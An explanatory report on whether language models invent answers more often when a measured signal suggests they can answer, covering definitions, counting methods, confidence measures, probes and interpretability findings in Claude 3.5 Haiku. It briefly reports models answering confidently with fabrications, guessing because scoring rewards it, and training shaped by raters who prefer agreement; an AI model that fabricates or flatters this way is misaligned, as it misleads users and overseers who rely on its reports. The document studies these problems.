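# Do language models make things up more when they think they know the answer?

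## What does the question mean, and what would count as "more"?

Language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, are computer programs that generate text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they also make up court rulings, give wrong dates of birth and name the wrong target for a cancer drug, all in the same fluent, assured tone. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations.

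One common explanation for made-up answers is that the model lacks the fact and produces something plausible instead. Another is that an internal signal wrongly indicates that the model can answer. If models make things up mostly when there is an internal signal of doubt, developers can train them to decline in those cases. If they do so mostly when there is no such signal, developers need a different remedy. But "mostly" can mean several things, and the same results can support either explanation, depending on which number is divided by which.

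### Hallucination and abstention

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even if the passage is true. Once models were answering questions without a source document, the term came to cover fluent text that is factually wrong.

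A sentence can be a hallucination in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a researcher testing general knowledge would not, because it is true.

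Liu and colleagues propose that every hallucination test specify a reference world $W$ (a document, a database, the real world), a policy $P$ for settling conflicts between sources, and a truth function $T$ that marks each claim as true, false or unknown. An output $y$ for an input $x$ counts as a hallucination exactly when $T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$ for some claim $c$ in $C(y)$, the set of claims the output makes. A bare "I don't know" makes no claim about the matter, so it cannot be a hallucination. A claim marked "unknown" doesn't count either, but ordinary usage is broader. If a model says the imaginary country of Freedonia has a population of two million, most people would say it made that up, whether or not anyone can show the number to be false. In what follows, hallucination therefore means a false *or unsupported* statement that a model gives as if it were true, though tests with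 an answer key mostly catch the false ones.

Papers also differ on whether a hallucination has to be stated "as if it were true". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences. Of these, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, however hesitant, 21% as text unfaithful to a source, and 4% as text that contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

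Kim and colleagues use the strict sense, which counts only confident errors, and they judge confidence by wording: a response is confident if it does not openly express uncertainty. A model can state a wrong date without hedging while its internal state shows clear signs of uncertainty, so a "confident falsehood" in this sense does not show that the model had a sign it could answer. Much of the confusion over the question comes from conflating the tone of an answer with the model's internal state.

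Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Hedged answers, such as "I am not sure, but maybe 1998", fall between abstaining and answering. Kim and colleagues group them with abstentions as expressed uncertainty, but a grader who looks only at the date would mark a hedged answer wrong if the date was wrong.

### Confabulation, in the clinic and in machine learning

"Confabulation", from the Latin *fabula* (story), came to machine learning from neurology and psychiatry. The 2023 review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* credits Korsakoff with first describing it, in patients with amnesia. In 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished spontaneous, dream-like inventions from "confabulations of embarrassment", which cover a gap in memory.

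Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a man with damage to the frontal part of the brain. Henry says, correctly, that he is married and has four children. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, but he has been married for thirty years. When asked how he came to have four children in four months, he says, also falsely, that they were adopted. Henry has no reliable memory to draw on, and he sincerely reports what seems plausible given the little he has.

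Psychologists have extended the word to healthy people who invent reasons. In a study by Nisbett and Wilson that Bortolotti discusses, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the rightmost pair. When the experimenters asked why, the shoppers mentioned features such as softness or colour, but never position. Coltheart and Turner's definition, which Bortolotti quotes, covers both Henry and the shoppers. It describes a person who does not know the answer, or has no access to it, and offers one "rather than saying 'I don't know'", with no intention to deceive.

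Researchers dispute whether patients who confabulate are filling gaps in memory. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, reject the idea. Their patients do not confabulate every time memory fails, or on questions that anybody would answer with "I don't know". Most of their confabulations are habits mistaken for particular events, as when someone who no longer has a job plans to go to work tomorrow. The 2013 article *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* accepts that gap-filling plays a part in some momentary confabulations but finds no link to the kind that patients spontaneously act upon. Contrary to Dalla Barba and La Corte's pattern, a patient in the 2023 case report *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* did confabulate at an elevated rate on "don't know" questions about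 personal episodes. The clinical evidence therefore leaves open whether confabulation fills a gap or misplaces something familiar, and calling a model's error a confabulation does not settle which of these happens in models.

In machine learning, the meaning of "confabulation" varies even more. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) note in *Confabulation* that some writers prefer the word because "hallucination" suggests that a model perceives things, that many others use the two interchangeably, and that one technical use refers to a mismatch between a model's answer and its internal representation of what is true. The most important conflict is between the definitions in two Oxford papers that share an author, Yarin Gal.

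*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that sets the model's random choices among likely next words. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained a common misconception. The paper's detection method looks for variation in meaning across repeated answers, so it will not catch consistent mistakes, as Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) news service.

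Kim and colleagues nearly reverse this, using "confabulation" for an error that persists. They ask the model the same question in many equivalent wordings, with varied instructions and sampling settings. If the original answer was wrong but the model answers at least one variant correctly, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If the model answers every variant wrongly and never expresses doubt, they call it a "confabulation". If the model never answers correctly but admits uncertainty at least once, they put the question in a separate class.

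The two definitions classify some errors differently. Asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues use this as an example of confabulation, but by Kim and colleagues' test the wrong answer would be a semantic illusion, because the model can also give the right one. Kim and colleagues' definition of confabulation includes a misconception that the model repeats under every wording, which Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude. The definitions overlap in other cases. Asked about the protein stard10, one model gave a different function nearly every time. If no rewording ever brought out the correct function or an admission of doubt, both groups would call the error a confabulation.

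A third definition, in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, combines the two ideas by describing confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge, which leads to arbitrary or inconsistent answers. This assumes that inconsistent answers come from a lack of knowledge. That is still in question, because the sotorasib model was inconsistent about something it could get right.

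Below, "confabulation" means a made-up answer, or a made-up account of one's reasons, given as if it were known. The term applies whether the invention varies or stays the same.

### A table of cases

In this report, a model "thinks it knows" when it shows a can-answer signal, which is any measured state or report indicating that it can answer. The signal might be a confidence percentage the model states, the probability it assigns to its answer, or a reading of its internal activity. The signal can be wrong, and it doesn't imply belief or awareness. Whether the model can actually produce the answer is a separate question. A fact is available if the model gives it under at least one tested wording, and missing if it never does.

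| | Can-answer signal on | Can-answer signal off |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact available** | Usually a correct answer. A wrong one is an error despite knowledge, with no sign of doubt to warn of it. | A needless abstention, or a hesitant answer. A wrong answer is still an error despite knowledge. |
| **Fact missing** | False familiarity, where a recognised name or topic sets off the signal, or a falsehood learned in training. An invented or mistaken answer follows. | Abstention, which is the right outcome, or else a guess. |
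| **Unanswerable question** (a separate class) | The model takes the question as put and supplies an answer that has no basis. | Abstention, or a reply that points out the fault in the question. |

The top two rows adapt a scheme from *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), which sorts wrong answers by whether the model has the knowledge and how certain it is. When the model has the knowledge, *HACK* calls an error made with certainty "certainty misalignment" and an uncertain one "hesitation". When the model lacks the knowledge, it calls them "uninformed guess" and "informed hedging" respectively. The scheme covers only wrong answers, so calculating how often a model goes wrong in a cell also requires the right answers and abstentions that belong there.

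Unanswerable questions get their own row because there is no fact that could be available or missing. They rest on a false premise, leave out needed information, or ask for something nobody can know. Knowledge can still help reveal that a question is unanswerable, but people don't always use it. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know that it was Noah.

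The boundaries in the table depend on researchers' choices. Most signals are scores, so researchers must choose a threshold for "on", and changing it moves questions from one column to the other. The rows depend on how a study defines knowledge. Simhi and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact only if it answers correctly and consistently under direct prompts, while Kim and colleagues require only one correct answer among the variants. Under the second rule, adding rewordings can turn a missing fact into an available one but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat their count of confabulations as an upper limit on the knowledge a model cannot reach. However, a lucky guess would also count as knowledge, which is a real possibility when a model makes many attempts at a question with few plausible answers.

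### Three ways to count

In an invented example, a model is asked 1,000 answerable questions. The signal is on for 800 of them, and the model gets 760 right and 40 wrong. The signal is off for the other 200. The model declines to answer 170 of those, gets 3 right and gets 27 wrong.

| | Signal on | Signal off |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 800 | 200 |
| Right | 760 | 3 |
| Declined | 0 | 170 |
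| Wrong | 40 | 27 |
| Wrong answers per question asked | 5% | 13.5% |
| Share of all 67 wrong answers | about 60% | about 40% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 100% | about 14% |

The *rate per question asked* divides wrong answers by all the questions in the column. By this measure, the model makes things up almost three times as often when the signal is off as when it is on. This rate shows whether a wrong answer is less likely when the signal is on.

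The *share of all wrong answers* is the fraction of errors made with the signal on. By this measure the result points the other way, since 40 of the 67 wrong answers, about 60%, came with the signal on. The signal was on for 80% of the questions, so even a low error rate produced many errors. This share matters to anyone who has to clean up a model's mistakes, because an alarm that sounds only when the signal is off would miss these errors. It is also the measure that depends most on the choice of questions. If the same model, with the same two error rates, were given 200 questions with the signal on and 800 with it off, the wrong answers would number 10 and 108, and the share with the signal on would fall from 60% to about 8%. A benchmark of obscure questions and a log of everyday ones can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

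*Invention among failures* is the share of a model's failures that are inventions rather than abstentions. With the signal on, the model never abstains, so all 40 failures are inventions. With the signal off, 27 of the 197 failures are inventions, or about 14%, and the other 170 are abstentions. This measure is closest to the everyday meaning of the question, which is whether a model that has no right answer makes one up or abstains. But the 100% follows from the example's assumption that the model always answers when the signal is on. If researchers define the signal by the model's tendency to answer, the result is true by definition.

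These results change if the model may not decline, even though it knows exactly what it knew before. Suppose the same 200 questions now yield 180 wrong answers and 20 right ones. The rate with the signal off rises from 13.5% to 90%. The share of wrong answers that came with the signal on drops from about 60% to about 18%, because it is now 40 out of 220. Invention among failures is 100% in both columns, so that measure no longer shows a difference between them. Many tests forbid or discourage declining, so a figure means little without the instruction that went with it. In Kim and colleagues' tests, adding one instruction that invited "I don't know" cut the share of errors labelled confabulation from 36% to 4%.

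The error rate per answer given is easy to mistake for the rate per question asked. With the signal off, the model gave 30 answers and 27 were wrong, which is 90%, the same as when it had to answer everything. The rate per question asked was only 13.5%, entirely because the model abstained on the other questions.

The three right answers in that column don't prove knowledge either, since they may be lucky guesses. The 2016 paper *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues that the definition of confabulation in human memory should not require falsity, because the same process can produce a true answer by accident. On that view, any of the three that were lucky guesses count as inventions, even though an answer key will mark them as correct.

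### What the rival explanations lead one to expect

Those who blame misplaced confidence expect most of the remaining errors in a well-behaved model to occur when its signal for knowing the answer is on, because the model usually declines to answer when the signal is off. Their claim is about the share of wrong answers that occur with the signal on and the share of failures that are invented answers, so a low error rate with the signal on does not refute it.

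If models make things up because they lack knowledge, the rate of made-up answers per question should rise as questions move past a model's knowledge boundary, the line between what it can answer correctly and what it cannot. Farquhar and colleagues partly support this, concluding that arbitrary errors are a principal category of the mistakes models make. But a model whose answers vary does not necessarily lack the fact.

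Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, emphasize incentives. They compare models to students in a hard exam, who guess when unsure because a blank earns nothing. In the *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they attribute this guessing to next-word prediction and to scoring by accuracy alone. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds another incentive from human raters, who prefer answers that agree with them and whose judgments shape a model's later training. If incentives are the main cause, the can-answer signal may be quite reliable, and the model may answer in spite of it. Wrong answers given when the signal is off should then rise and fall with the scoring and with permission to decline, even though the model's knowledge stays the same.

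*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that hallucination is unavoidable, because no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. The proof does not show whether those errors occur with the signal on or off. Abstaining prevents errors only as far as the signal is reliable. A model that abstained whenever it registered doubt would still give all 40 of the wrong answers in the left-hand column.

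## How can one tell whether a model thinks it can answer?

Researchers have several ways to measure whether a model thinks it can answer a question, and these can give different results for the same answer. So the number of errors a study finds in cases where the model thinks it can answer depends on which measure the study used.

### Ranking and calibration

Most studies evaluate a signal by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC or AUC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones.

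Calibration is the match between confidence and the frequency of being right. Answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers often sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps, giving the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. A model that states 60% for every answer and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. A model that states 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one has a perfect AUROC but is badly overconfident. The common finding that models are overconfident therefore doesn't show that they are more confident when wrong.

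Of the three counts, AUROC relates to the rate of wrong answers per question asked. A value well above 0.5 means that errors generally become rarer as the signal rises. AUROC doesn't show what share of all wrong answers occurred when the signal was on. Most of the tests below score an answer to every question, so they don't show how often the model would have abstained.

### The probability of the first token

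Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, use the first token that belongs to the answer itself, skipping openings such as "Answer:". They keep the 100 most likely candidates, rescale their probabilities $p_i$ to add up to 1, and compute

$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \log p_i$$

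$H$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. The score $\phi$ is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. If two tokens split the probability evenly, $\phi$ is still about 0.85, so a sensible threshold for "on" would have to be close to 1.

Gabriel and Wang tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (small by current standards) on 1,000 questions from PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, and 1,000 from the quiz collection TriviaQA. The score's AUROC averaged 0.82. They point out that the score cannot flag a falsehood to which the model assigns a high probability. It may also miss uncertainty that arises later in the answer, since a wrong year can begin with the same digits as the right one.

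Averaging the entropy over the whole answer would include those later tokens, but it would also include uncertainty about wording. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that a model may be unsure which of several equally good phrasings to use while being certain of the answer. In tests of models that handle both images and text, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of the single most uncertain token worked better than the average. All these scores require access to token probabilities, which some companies withhold.

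### Agreement across repeated answers

One can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it chooses words, and count how many replies match its main answer. With ten extra replies per question, Gabriel and Wang obtained a mean AUROC of 0.791 when replies had to match word for word and 0.793 when they had to match in meaning. Adding agreement in meaning to the first-token score raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, so the two seem to measure much the same uncertainty on short factual questions.

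Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, refines the idea by measuring how the replies spread over different meanings. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes it, a separate language model first checks whether each of two replies implies the other. If so, they go into the same group. The method then adds up the probabilities of the replies in each group and takes the entropy over the groups:

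$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c)\log P(c)$$

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times, and each reply has equal weight. Six replies mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

If the six Canberra replies came in three different wordings, two of each, entropy over the exact wordings would be about 1.56, which overstates the model's doubt. Ten replies naming different cities would give a semantic entropy of 2.30, and ten naming the same city would give 0, whether that city was Canberra or Sydney.

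The method cannot catch mistakes that a model makes consistently. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when LLaMA3-8B-Instruct answered questions from the SQuAD collection ten times each, its replies were identical for about 12% of its hallucinations. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error "self-consistent" if the main answer and 15 further samples all agree in meaning and are wrong. These are the cases to count when asking whether models make things up while a signal indicates that they can answer. The 12% is a share of wrong answers, and it would rise if the signal still counted as "on" when one or two replies differed.

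High semantic entropy indicates uncertainty but not its cause, as *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes. Results also vary greatly between tests. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy alone, although the paper used it as a baseline for its own detector, which combines 31 features.

### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Some researchers ask for a number from 0 to 100. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and asks it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale.

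Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, developed two less direct methods in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In one, called P(True), the model judges whether a proposed answer is correct, and the researchers use the probability it assigns to "True" instead of the word it writes. A common version asks a yes-or-no question and computes

$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

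In the other method, called P(IK) for "I know", they trained the model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. P(True) rates a particular answer, whereas P(IK) is predicted before any answer exists, so it is closer to a sign that the model *can* answer.

When models state their confidence as a number, they tend to choose one near the top of the scale. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* found that 80.7% of usable ratings from image-and-text models were at the maximum, whether or not the answer was right. Tied ratings cannot rank answers, which keeps the AUROC near 0.5.

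A model's confidence ratings can also be far too high. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, had two models of 3 billion parameters answer PopQA questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. The calibration errors were 0.49 and 0.57, meaning that stated confidence differed from accuracy by about 50 percentage points. The researchers cut the errors to 0.11 and 0.02 by altering activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to each word) in ten components of each model while it gave its ratings. The answers had already been written, so the change affected only the ratings. An overconfident model's calibration improves when it gives lower ratings, even if the ratings for right and wrong answers fall equally.

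Zhao and colleagues also replaced the model's wrong answers with the correct ones and measured how its preference for high ratings changed. The preference grew stronger for some questions, barely changed for others, and dropped sharply for a third group, where the model rated its own wrong answers above the correct ones.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives evidence that a model's stated rating is connected to how it produced the answer, rather than made up on request. Activations that predict the rating form while the model is answering, before anyone has asked for a rating, and they carry information beyond the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

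### Probes before the answer

A probe avoids asking the model anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded six open models' activations at the last token of each question, before any answer. They then let the models answer, marked the answers, and averaged the activations separately for questions answered correctly ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and incorrectly ($\mu_{\text{false}}$). With $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$ and $\mu$ the midpoint between the two averages, a new question with activations $h$ scores

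$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

A high probe score means the model's state resembles its usual state before a right answer. As few as 160 example questions were enough to train a robust probe. Kadavath and colleagues had tried something similar on older proprietary models but released no code.

A probe may get a good AUROC without detecting anything like self-assessment. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained classifiers on the text of the question instead of the model's activations. On TriviaQA these did better than the probe for five of the six models, presumably because some questions are recognisably harder than others. The probe did better on new subjects. When trained on TriviaQA and tested on which country a city belongs to, it had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.88, compared with 0.66 to 0.71 for the text classifiers. This suggests that the activations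 contain some information about the model's abilities that the question's wording does not.

Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions even though the prompt pressed for an answer. The probe gave these questions lower scores than those the models answered wrongly. High-scoring errors included near misses about famous people, such as giving A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

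Probes work less well on reasoning problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the trivia-trained probe scored between 0.50 and 0.60. A model may have no result to assess before it starts working through a problem. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that, for the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, a linear probe reached 0.64 and a more flexible, non-linear one reached 0.76. Some of the information was therefore present, but the linear probe could not extract it.

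The table below gives AUROCs on factual questions. The figures for three small models are averages from Gabriel and Wang, and those for six open models are ranges from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. The SimpleQA results come from *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025), which used P(True) as the model's rating and the probability of the whole answer instead of that of the first token. SimpleQA is a collection of short questions chosen to be hard for leading models.

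| Signal | PopQA, three small models | TriviaQA, three small models | TriviaQA, six open models | SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.875 | 0.764 | – | 0.800 | 0.773 |
| Agreement in meaning | 0.839 | 0.748 | – | 0.750 | 0.748 |
| Model's own rating | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.644 | 0.617 |
| Probe before the answer | – | – | 0.73–0.83 | – | – |

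The models' own ratings are the weakest signal in every column, but they are almost never worse than chance.

### Are models most confident when they fabricate?

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) report the opposite for stated confidence. They asked models from four families (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) "How confident are you in this answer?" and found AUCs of 0.28 to 0.36. At those values, a fabrication would get a higher stated confidence than a correct answer in 64% to 72% of pairs. If this held generally, high stated confidence would be a warning sign of fabrication.

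Mason and Anand's prompts differ greatly from ordinary questions because half of the 200 are designed to trigger fabrication. People do sometimes ask chatbots about a paper that doesn't exist, but such questions are a much smaller share of what they ask. Of these 100 prompts, 25 each are about fictional people and papers, historical events that never happened, fabricated citations, and the future, private matters or the impossible. The other 100 have answers. Eighty ask about common facts in areas such as geography and science, and 20 ask about odd truths, such as wombats' cube-shaped droppings.

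The set also has few questions about real but obscure facts, where ordinary factual errors are common. It mostly compares facts that most models know with questions that nobody could answer. High confidence on the fabrications could therefore be a reaction to false premises, and might not carry over to errors about real facts, such as a wrong birth year for a real person.

The evidence for the inversion is thin even on these prompts. Mason and Anand report the range of 0.28 to 0.36 in the abstract and introduction, but they give no table of the ratings and don't explain how they turned them into scores. They give much more detail on token entropy, for which they report an AUC of 0.757, but that figure measures how well entropy separates answerable from unanswerable prompts, not right from wrong answers. Their formal proofs concern whether a supervisor who sees only a model's text can tell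 an honest answer from a plausible fabrication, and don't imply that stated confidence is higher for fabrications.

Two of their four models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, also appear in Gabriel and Wang's tests on ordinary trivia. There, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.70, so wrong answers tended to get *lower* ratings than right ones. The difference in prompts most likely explains the reversal, though the two studies may also have asked for confidence in different ways.

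The gap is larger in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, answer PopQA questions with a confidence score. Whenever the model abstained, it was made to give a best guess. Among the 56% of all answers with the highest stated confidence, 32% were wrong. The paper's reported rates imply that about 81% of the remaining answers were wrong.

If the top 56% count as "signal on", the model answered 32% of questions wrongly with the signal on and 81% with it off, and only about a third of all wrong answers came with it on. Zong and colleagues chose the cut-off to match how often another prompt led the model to answer, and a different cut-off would change these figures. PopQA's many obscure questions also lower the share of wrong answers that came with the signal on. A model can be less confident on average in its wrong answers than in its right ones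 and still be much too confident in them. Confidence was still miscalibrated here, with stated confidence differing from accuracy by about 17 percentage points on average.

Models are therefore not most confident when they fabricate answers to ordinary factual questions. They may be when asked about invented people and papers, but finding out would require a test with published ratings.

### Confidence in rival answers

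A high rating for a wrong answer may not mean that the model favours that answer over others. For example, a model that has no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan may give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The claims can't both be true, so the ratings should add up to no more than 100%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin, who give this example, use the term *suggestibility* for a model's tendency to become more confident in a claim after being shown it, especially when the model has little information of its own.

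To test this, Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B generate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The model rated each candidate separately by P(True), and they added up the ratings, giving less weight to candidates that overlapped in meaning. If the ratings consistently reflected what the model didn't know, the total should be near 1 when it had answered correctly and near 0 when it had not. Some wrongly answered questions had totals near 0, but others had very high ones. Both the mean and the median total were higher for wrong answers than for right ones, with the model endorsing more rival answers when its own was wrong.

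A rating of 90% means little if the model would also give 80% to three incompatible answers. Dividing the rating of the main answer by the total corrects for this. The AUC rose from 0.817 to 0.853 for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, and from 0.644 to 0.729 for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. Studies that ask for a single rating will therefore classify some errors as "signal on" when the model would have accepted any plausible suggestion. Suggestibility might also explain part of Mason and Anand's result, since a prompt about a fictional syndrome implies that the syndrome exists, but nobody appears to have tested this.

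The answer a model is most likely to write can also differ from the one it rates highest. For Qwen3-8B, the two matched on only 592 of the 1,000 questions. On the rest, whether the model seems to think it can answer may depend on whether a study measures how likely it is to write an answer or how highly it rates one.

### What a correctness probe reads

Researchers usually train probes on right and wrong answers and say the probes detect correctness. But these probes could just as well be detecting whether the model judges its answer correct, because a model usually endorses its right answers and often rejects its wrong ones. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two by looking at cases where the model misjudged its answer.

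Lu sampled eight answers per question from four models of up to 14 billion parameters, on maths problems and on questions whose answers were actors' names. For each question that got both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each and asked the model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept a pair only if the model's probability of "Yes" was at least 70% or at most 30% for both answers. If a model answers 14 × 14 with 197 in one sample and 196 in another, then endorses 197 and rejects 196, the wrong answer is self-endorsed and the right one is self-rejected. A probe for correctness should score 196 higher, while a probe for the model's opinion should score 197 higher.

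The probes followed the model's opinion of its answers, even though Lu trained them only on whether the answers were right. They used activations at the answer's final token, before the model saw the question about whether it believed the answer. When a probe trained on maths was tested on actors, or the reverse, it tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers the model rejected. This held in all eight comparisons, with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.87.

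Lu then used both labels to isolate one direction in the activations associated with self-judgement and another associated with correctness. On the conflict cases, the self-judgement direction carried over between subjects, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction scored between 0.17 and 0.44, so it tended to rank the answers the wrong way round. The pattern was similar on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. One exception was Llama-3.1-8B tested within maths alone, where both directions worked and the correctness direction did slightly better.

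A probe that tracks the model's opinion of its own answer will miss errors that the model treats as true. That makes it less useful for catching errors, but more useful for testing whether models make things up when they "think they know", because the test needs a signal that can be high when the answer is wrong. A perfect correctness probe would give every wrong answer a low score, so researchers could never find an error with a high score, whatever the model thought it knew.

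Lu included only strong judgements and only questions with both a right and a wrong answer, so the results don't show how often models endorse their own errors in normal use. Lu also notes that a model's judgement may reflect commitment to its answer as much as any check of it. And since the model sees its answer when it judges, suggestibility could make it more likely to endorse that answer. Having it rate rival answers separately, as Wang and Stengel-Eskin did, would help show how large this effect is.

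Lu read the activations at the end of the answer, when the model had already chosen to give one. A signal that leads a model to answer or decline has to be present earlier, where Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues placed their probe. Nobody has yet shown that their probe also follows the model's opinion when that opinion is wrong. But questions that drew "I don't know" scored low on the probe, which suggests that it detects something related to the choice between answering and declining.

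## What inside a model decides whether it answers or declines?

A probe can show that a model's activations differ before right and wrong answers, but not whether that difference affects the response. To test this, researchers change the activations and see whether the response changes. In the best-known account based on such experiments, the model declines by default, and recognising the subject of a question turns the refusal off. If that is right, models should invent answers mainly when they recognise a name but lack the fact. Later experiments confirm that models carry a signal of familiarity, but it is less tightly linked to the response than this account implies, and the link differs from one model to another.

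### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the model. It was built from 30 million *features*, which are patterns of activity that often appear with one concept, such as Texas or first names. For a given prompt, they mapped which features strengthened or weakened which others in producing the next word. Because the map describes the stand-in, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the same features in Claude itself.

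Researchers asked Claude which sport each of two people plays. For Michael Jordan, Claude answered "Basketball". For Michael Batkin, an invented name, it replied with an apology that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. Without the chat format, the same model continued the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Claude's later training as an assistant discourages that kind of guess.

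According to the map, the choice between answering and declining works like this:

1. The chat format alone activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push Claude towards an apology whatever the question is.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. The word "sport" activates features that push towards naming a sport. For Batkin, the push towards an apology is stronger.
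4. For Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude says "Basketball".

The "known answer" features thus act as a signal that Claude can answer, and this signal is present before Claude writes anything. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened these features in the Batkin prompt, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened them in the Jordan prompt, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

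Most of the other tests also matched the map, but strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change the features by large amounts, compared with their normal activity, to get interesting effects. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### A familiar author and the wrong paper

The same features help explain an error that Claude made without any interference. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That is a real and famous paper, but Karpathy did not write it. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, Claude said it could not confidently name a paper.

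For Batson, none of the "known answer" features from the earlier prompts were active. For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues weakened the "known" features enough, Claude declined to answer. Karpathy's name had apparently activated these features even though Claude couldn't recall one of his papers.

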